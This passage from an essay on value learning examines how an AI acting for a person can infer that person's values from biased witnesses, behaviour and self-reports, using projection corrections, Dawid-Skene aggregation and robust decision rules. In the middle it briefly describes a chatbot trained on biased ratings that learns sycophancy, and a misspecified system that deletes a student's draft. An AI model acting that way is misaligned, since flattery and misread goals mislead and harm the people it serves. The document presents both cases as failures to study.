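They want to replace the target altogether for assistants that act across a person's whole life. Where someone's preferences are incomplete or conflict over time, the AI should follow standards for a good assistant, negotiated by the people affected. Under such standards, Daniel's system might have to consult his children and avoid large irreversible gifts. That is sensible advice for acting when his values are unclear, but it doesn't settle what they were.

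### The target decides what counts as bias

Suppose Daniel rated family 6 out of 6 for importance, and his children, going by how he spent his time, rated it 3 for him. Which rating is three points off depends on whether his values are defined by what he said or by what he did. Until someone chooses a definition, no further data could show whose rating is wrong.

| Daniel's values are | Best evidence | Noise | What counts as bias |
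|---|---|---|---|
| What he avowed | His sincere statements | Lapses and habits | His children underrate family because they go by his calendar |
| What he did | His calendar and spending, and his children's memories of his actions | Good intentions | He overrates family because he wants to look like a good father |
| What he endorsed on reflection | Regrets, resolutions and apologies | Acts he regretted, and things he said to please people | His calendar overrates work if he hated the late meetings |
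| What he would want if fully informed | Choices he made after long thought and with accurate beliefs | Choices based on false beliefs | His words and his calendar both mislead if he wrongly thought nobody missed him |
| Partly constructed when someone asks | Many answers, with the wording and setting of each | Accidents, such as a misheard question | One way of asking passes for the whole truth |

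In Skimina and Cieciuch's study, Polish informants rated caring as less important to people than those people did themselves. The people may have been flattering themselves, or their friends may have missed how much caring matters to them. Which explanation is right depends partly on which row of the table we use to define a person's values. Who knows a person better, the question the asymmetry model addresses, also depends partly on that choice, because we can't judge how accurate an account of someone's values is without first deciding what counts as their values.

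Developers make this choice too, often without discussing it. They count what people say about themselves when they train a model to reproduce questionnaire answers, and what people do when they test it on economic games. A model could get better at predicting one and worse at predicting the other without becoming more or less accurate about a person's values in general.

The right target depends on what the system is for. If Daniel's old firm wants to know whether he would have agreed to fund the apprenticeship, his past behaviour is the natural guide, weaknesses included. But a system that spends his money on his behalf has no reason to reproduce failings he hated in himself. For that purpose, the best of the five targets seems to be what he endorsed on reflection, corrected for clear factual mistakes. Well-meaning witnesses can distort this target more easily than the others, because they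 will tend to report that he endorsed whatever they think he should have. The system should therefore look for evidence of the endorsement in something Daniel himself wrote or did, such as a letter of apology to his daughter, or the year he turned down a promotion and then took it after all.

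## How should a value-learning system treat biased witnesses?

Vera's brother rates her attachment to tradition at 1.2, on a scale where the average person scores 0 and about two thirds of people fall between −1 and 1. He rates his own at 1.5. He may be projecting his own attachment onto her, so Vera's system has to decide how much weight to give his rating of her.

A value-learning system could take a witness's rating at face value, discount it as noisy, subtract the bias, or learn from data what errors witnesses tend to make. It could also look for more evidence and stay uncertain in the meantime.

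### What the brother's rating is worth

Even a system that trusts the brother shouldn't conclude from his rating that Vera scores 1.2, because ratings contain noise and most people are closer to the average. If people's values and the noise in his rating both have a variance of 1, the best guess is 0.6, halfway between his rating and the average of 0.

AI developers commonly take people's ratings of a chatbot's answers at face value when they train it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that a systematic bias in those ratings becomes part of what the chatbot learns to pursue. If raters, on average, favour agreement with the user strongly enough, the chatbot learns to treat agreement as valuable in itself.

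Suppose witnesses are known to add 0.4 of their own score to their ratings of other people. (This figure is invented, and much higher than the Polish pairs' ratings suggest.) Without data on the brother's own values, the system can only treat projection as extra noise. That adds 0.16 (0.4²) to the noise variance, and the estimate falls to 0.56 (1.2 ÷ 2.16). A heavier discount would only move Vera's estimate closer to the average. It would also treat a brother who loves tradition the same as one who dislikes it, although a rating of 1.2 is stronger evidence when it comes from the second.

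Knowing that the brother scores 1.5, the system can subtract the projection instead:

rating = Vera's value + 0.4 × brother's value + noise

Subtracting 0.6 from his rating leaves 0.6, and halving that as before gives 0.3. But this assumes that siblings are no more alike than strangers. If their values correlate at 0.3, the brother's own score already suggests that Vera is at about 0.45 (0.3 × 1.5), with a remaining variance of 0.91. His corrected rating of 0.6 then moves the estimate up a little:

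0.45 + (0.91 ÷ 1.91) × (0.6 − 0.45) ≈ 0.52

| What the system does | Estimate for Vera |
|---|---|
| Takes the rating at face value | 0.60 |
| Treats projection as extra noise | 0.56 |
| Subtracts projection and ignores real likeness | 0.30 |
| Subtracts projection, with siblings correlating at 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Subtracts projection, with siblings correlating at 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Subtracts projection, with siblings correlating at 0.50 | 0.69 |

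The brother's love of tradition is a reason to distrust his rating of his sister, but it is also evidence that she values tradition too. If the true correlation between siblings' values is about 0.35, the two effects cancel, and his own score makes no difference to the estimate of hers. If the correlation is 0.30, correcting for projection while ignoring real likeness makes the estimate 0.22 too low, whereas making no correction makes it only 0.08 too high.

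These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Even the estimate of 0.52 has a standard deviation of about 0.69, so for Vera alone, a second good source would help more than a better correction. The correction matters more to a company whose system acts for thousands of people, because uncorrected errors would all shift its estimates of those people's values towards their relatives' values.

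### Learning error rates from agreement

In practice, nobody would tell the system that the brother projects with a weight of 0.4. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the right answers. They designed the method for medical records, but it works for any group of observers who judge the same cases.

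Imagine that three ward managers, Ann, Beth and Carol, each say whether tradition was important to each of 200 nurses. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each nurse, take the majority's answer as provisionally true.
2. Count how often each manager said yes about nurses who provisionally value tradition, and how often about nurses who don't.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each nurse values tradition, giving more weight to managers who seem reliable.
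4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the algorithm calculates the probability that a nurse values tradition, given the managers' answers about that nurse. It starts with the share of all nurses who value tradition and, for each manager, multiplies by how often that manager gives the same answer about nurses who value tradition. It then repeats the calculation for the possibility that the nurse doesn't value tradition and compares the two results.

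Suppose tradition matters to half of the nurses, and Ann judges 90% of them correctly while Beth and Carol each judge 60% correctly. The majority would be right 79% of the time. But Ann would agree with each of the others on 58% of the nurses, while Beth and Carol would agree with each other on only 52%. If the managers' errors are independent, the system can work out each manager's accuracy from these rates of agreement. It would then follow Ann whenever she disagreed with the other two, and be right 90% of the time.

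The witnesses would agree just as often if Ann were wrong 90% of the time and the others 60%. The method therefore has to assume witnesses are generally better than chance, much as a system that learns from behaviour has to assume people tend to pursue what they want.

Dawid and Skene's algorithm is especially useful when observers' errors consistently lean in one direction. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations in which three annotators labelled each product. When the annotators' error rates depended on the product's true category, the algorithm recovered 88.1% of the labels, compared with 79.4% for majority vote.

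A method that assumes witnesses make mistakes independently works badly when they share errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI annotators, two of which have similar training and tend to make the same mistakes. The method counts those two annotators' agreement as two separate pieces of evidence and chooses the wrong answer, even when it has the correct error rate for each annotator.

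Vera's system could add witnesses by having several language models read her diary, but they would share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and judges' errors were no less correlated between model families than within them.

Vera's brother and colleague present a more basic difficulty, because there are only two of them and each has described only Vera. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that answers alone are enough to estimate error rates if at least three informative annotators make independent errors. The system also can't tell from a single rating whether the brother overrates everyone's attachment to tradition or Vera really was attached to it. Asking him about her other values would produce more ratings, but they would all reflect the same view of her.

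### Testing the witnesses

The system could instead ask the brother to describe people whose answers it can obtain. If five relatives fill in the questionnaire and he rates each of them too, the system can compare his ratings with their answers. This also accounts for real similarities between him and his relatives, because a cousin who loves tradition will say so herself.

If the brother's ratings of tradition run 0.6 too high, five relatives would give an estimate of that bias with a standard error of about 0.45 (1 ÷ √5), even if their own answers contained no noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take 25. Few families could supply that many, so the system should combine the brother's results with the average bias that researchers find in larger groups of witnesses.

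Researchers already do something similar with annotators. For *VGGSounder* (2025), a test for AI models that process sound and video, they measured each annotator's errors on clips with trusted labels and used the results as the starting point for Dawid and Skene's algorithm.

But calibration can't detect errors that the witness shares with the answer key. *AltRA-Test* (2026) makes this point about tests of AI judges, where a judge that repeats the human annotators' errors will seem accurate. Vera's cousins may likewise believe flattering family stories about themselves. If her brother's account is checked against theirs, he will look accurate if he repeats the stories and biased if he corrects them. Calibrating him on his cousins may also miss a bias about Vera, since he may be sentimental about her even if he is fair about them.

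Witnesses should also describe themselves, preferably before they describe Vera. Without the brother's own score of 1.5, the system can't tell whether a rating of 1.2 came from a traditionalist or from someone who finds tradition tiresome.

Asking witnesses for incidents rather than judgments would also help. When a brother says his sister "loved tradition," he combines what he saw with his interpretation of it. If he says instead that she drove for two hours one Easter to borrow their grandmother's baking tin, the system can interpret the trip for itself and check the date against her emails. He might still remember only the incidents that fit his picture of her, so the system should also ask when she skipped a family custom and whether anyone minded.

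Contradictions can expose some shared errors. A model that accepts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them, so *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts the contradictions that several models share to get a minimum for their shared error without an answer key. Vera's system could ask her witnesses, in separate conversations, whether she would have kept the Easter customs if nobody else cared, and later whether she kept them mainly for other people's sake. If they all said yes to both, at least one of their beliefs about her would need another look. The test would miss a false story that is consistent and that everyone believes.

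### Learning people's mistakes along with their values

Vera's own behaviour is also biased evidence of her values, because she made mistakes and gave in to temptation. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The natural explanation is that the student underestimated the work. A system that could explain mistakes only by impatience might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she can spend more nights writing.

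Shah and colleagues tested whether an AI could learn such biases instead of having a programmer specify them. They simulated people moving around a grid with rewards in some squares. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network learned how these people turned rewards into actions, and the researchers used it to infer rewards from new behaviour. They scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

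| What the method assumed | Share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| People always choose the best action | 67.0% |
| People make random mistakes, with costly ones rarer | 79.7% |
| Nothing about the bias, but it saw 7,000 examples with known rewards | 89.5% |
| People are close to optimal, with details learned from behaviour | 86.4% |
| Nothing about the bias, with no known rewards | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. Without known rewards or the assumption that people are fairly competent, the system learned almost nothing about what they wanted.

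Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network planned imprecisely. For people who made no mistakes, an exact planner achieved 98.1%, while the two learned versions achieved about 87% and 86%. Shah and colleagues therefore concluded that much of the benefit of learning the bias could not be gained until such networks improved.

Later work has largely removed this obstacle. Schwarzer and colleagues built a model that doesn't have to learn a planner first, and it came close to the maximum score on the same test for every kind of simulated person. The model also inferred what a robot arm should pick up and where to put it from gestures towards the goal in which nothing was picked up.

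Robot experiments suggest that a consistent bias can do less harm than noise. The model did much better when an arm reached for a predictably wrong place than when its movements were very random, because it could learn to correct a predictable error. Likewise, a brother whose ratings are always half a point too high is more useful, once the system knows this, than one whose ratings are right on average but erratic.

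A person's biases can even reveal preferences that wouldn't show if she were perfectly rational. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person keeps away from a hole regardless of which of two prizes is larger, so an observer can't tell which prize she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, which shows which one she prefers, but only if the observer knows she is an optimist.

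Applying this to Vera is still difficult, because nobody has a record of people's true values to train a model on. Watching people for longer doesn't always help either. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who learn from experience but misperceive how well things turned out. It proves that someone with a fixed bias of this kind can behave exactly like an unbiased person in different circumstances. If Vera remembered half of her dull Sundays as pleasant, her visits would look just like those of someone who remembered accurately and whose Sundays were pleasant more often.

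An observer who can intervene has a better chance of detecting bias. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of deliberate failures can expose confirmation bias, because an unbiased person gives up on an option that keeps failing, while a biased one explains the failures away. The same test can reveal nothing about a fixed bias. A system should not arrange failures for Vera, but it could test her witnesses more gently, for example by showing her brother that she spent three Easters abroad and didn't mention the customs in any email. If such evidence never changes his rating, the system should doubt that he based it on evidence.

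### How much a small mistake matters

Slightly misjudging how much the brother projects his own values onto Vera does limited damage. Suppose siblings' values correlate at 0.3 and the system assumes a projection weight of 0.4, which gives an estimate of 0.52 for Vera. If the true weight is 0.2, the estimate should be 0.66, and if it is 0.6, the estimate should be 0.38. Small modelling errors can do far more damage when a system infers values from behaviour.

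In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that when actions can vary continuously, like the force on a joystick, a system can always get some possible person's wants badly wrong even though that person behaves almost exactly as its model predicts. They also show that such a person has to deviate from the model at precisely the actions the system happened to observe, which is unlikely in practice.

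The encouraging result assumes, roughly, that wanting something more never makes a person less inclined to choose it. Then

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 ÷ *c*) × error in the model of behaviour

*c* is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on what the person wants. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people landing a spacecraft in a game, often badly because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers made their model of the players more realistic, its estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved. But that estimate was a single number, which is much simpler than a person's values.

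Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between two reward functions, because slightly wanting something and slightly disliking it are numerically close but lead to opposite choices.

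Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error about how much a person discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to, can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. Their measure compares reward functions based on how they rank different courses of action. Only errors about how reliably she picks the better option are harmless.

An error this small can matter because of potential shaping, for example extra points that Vera gains when she arrives at her mother's house and loses when she leaves. The points cancel if she doesn't discount the future, but about 1% of them remain if the system then plans with a discount factor of 0.99. Ten extra points would leave only 0.1, but ten thousand would leave 100, enough to outweigh everything else she cares about.

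The worst cases therefore depend on enormous hidden rewards that nobody would attribute to Vera. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their results, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true function. We also can't tell from their theorems how often real systems would make such errors. A sensible precaution is to repeat the inference with several plausible discount rates and models of human error, and to act only on conclusions that hold under all of them.

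Combining different kinds of evidence should also help. *MAVRL* (2026) infers one reward function from several types of feedback at once, with a separate model of how each type arises. A system with records, testimony and self-reports needs such a method, but the paper notes that relatively few researchers have worked on this.

### When the odd one out is right

Correcting for a witness's bias can discard the most valuable information in their account. Suppose Vera's brother and aunt say she was devout, and her colleague says she had lost her faith. If all three are independent and right 80% of the time, and the system starts with even odds, the chance that Vera was devout is 80%.

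But suppose Vera hid her doubts from her family and confided only in the colleague. Her brother and aunt would have called her devout whether or not she was, so their statements are not evidence. With only the colleague's statement left, the chance that she was devout falls to 20%. The same three statements can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on which witnesses could have known about her doubts.

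Dawid and Skene's algorithm would tend to make this worse by counting the colleague's disagreement as a sign of unreliability. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found this problem in data where people could reasonably disagree about whether something was safe. The algorithm assumes each case has one true answer, so it treated the minority's legitimate disagreement as incompetence.

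A system should therefore check how a witness knows something before deciding how much to discount the account. If the colleague can say when Vera told her and what prompted it, her account deserves more weight than her general record suggests. The brother's love of tradition might have distorted his view of Vera, but it might also be why she talked about the family's customs only with him.

When judges agree on a label, *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI systems, considers both that the label is right and that the judges share a bias, and updates both possibilities as new judgments arrive. This approach could also work for disagreement. Vera's system could keep "the colleague is mistaken" and "the colleague knew something private" as separate possibilities until it finds evidence that distinguishes them.

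### Witnesses who stand to gain

Since the hospice closed, Vera's colleague has started collecting for a children's charity. She says Vera would have wanted her forty pounds to go there.

She may be right, and she may sincerely believe it even if she is wrong. Suppose she would say this 95% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it weren't. Her statement then raises the odds that it is true by only about a third. If she had said that Vera wouldn't have cared for the charity, the odds would have fallen to a sixth of what they were (5% against 30%). The system should therefore give the most weight to what witnesses say against their own interest.

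Testing the colleague on questions about other people wouldn't reveal this bias. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that Dawid and Skene's model assumes annotators behave consistently. But someone who is honest about her cousins' values when nothing depends on the answer can still slant her account when money is at stake.

A witness who knows how the system works could also exploit its corrections. If Vera's brother hopes her savings will restore the family's church, he might claim to be indifferent to tradition. A system that only subtracted projection would then raise its estimate for Vera from 0.3 to 0.6. If it also allowed for real similarities between the siblings, its estimate would rise only from 0.52 to 0.57.

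The system can reduce these problems by interviewing witnesses before they know which decision is at stake, and by asking what they would gain from each outcome. It should also rely more on incidents it can check. But it shouldn't exclude everyone with a stake in the decision, because the people who know someone best are often the ones who will inherit from her, care for her or share her home.

### Acting while several explanations remain

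The evidence may still fit several accounts of what Vera valued. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, describe Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. She may have said toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. A system that treats both sources as reliable and multiplies their probabilities can end up confident in something neither supports. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend that the system instead become less certain and keep its options open until it learns more.

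One example is a simulated cook that doesn't know whether someone wants cake or toast. It should make dough, which both require, and then stop. But if the person might also want pasta, even making dough is a mistake, because the pasta needs the flour. So how cautiously a system should act depends on how many possibilities it takes seriously.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) give a rule for choosing cautiously in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each option, the system finds the greatest loss it could cause under any reward function that fits the evidence. It then chooses the option for which this loss is smallest. The table applies the rule to Vera's forty pounds, with invented losses from 0 to 10.

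| Option | She cared about dying people nearby | She kept a family custom of giving to the sick | She gave so that her colleague wouldn't notice her stopping | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give £40 a month to the nearest hospice | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Give ten years' donations (£4,800) at once | 2 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Stop giving and save the money | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The monthly payment has the smallest worst-case loss, 4, partly because the system can cancel it if it learns more. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for the decision. If this loss is too high, the system should look for more evidence before acting. In Vera's case, it could check whether she ever gave to the sick when nobody from work would know. If the answer ruled out the third explanation, the worst-case loss for monthly payments would fall to 1.

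The rule gives an unlikely explanation as much influence as a likely one. If the system hadn't ruled out the possibility that Vera hated everything she paid for, every option would look terrible. When the system has rough probabilities, it should weight the losses by them and add a penalty for actions it can't undo. Krasheninnikov and colleagues apply such a penalty to individual actions rather than whole plans, so a system can begin an ambitious plan and pause before the irreversible step.

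Sometimes there is no time to pause. If Vera catches pneumonia, doctors can put her on a breathing machine and take her off it later, but if they withhold it and she dies, a diary entry showing that she wanted it will come too late. This is a reason to start treatment while her brother and the system search for anything she wrote about such machines. The reason is weaker if they already have good evidence that she would have found even a few days on one unbearable, and it also weakens as they run out of places to look.
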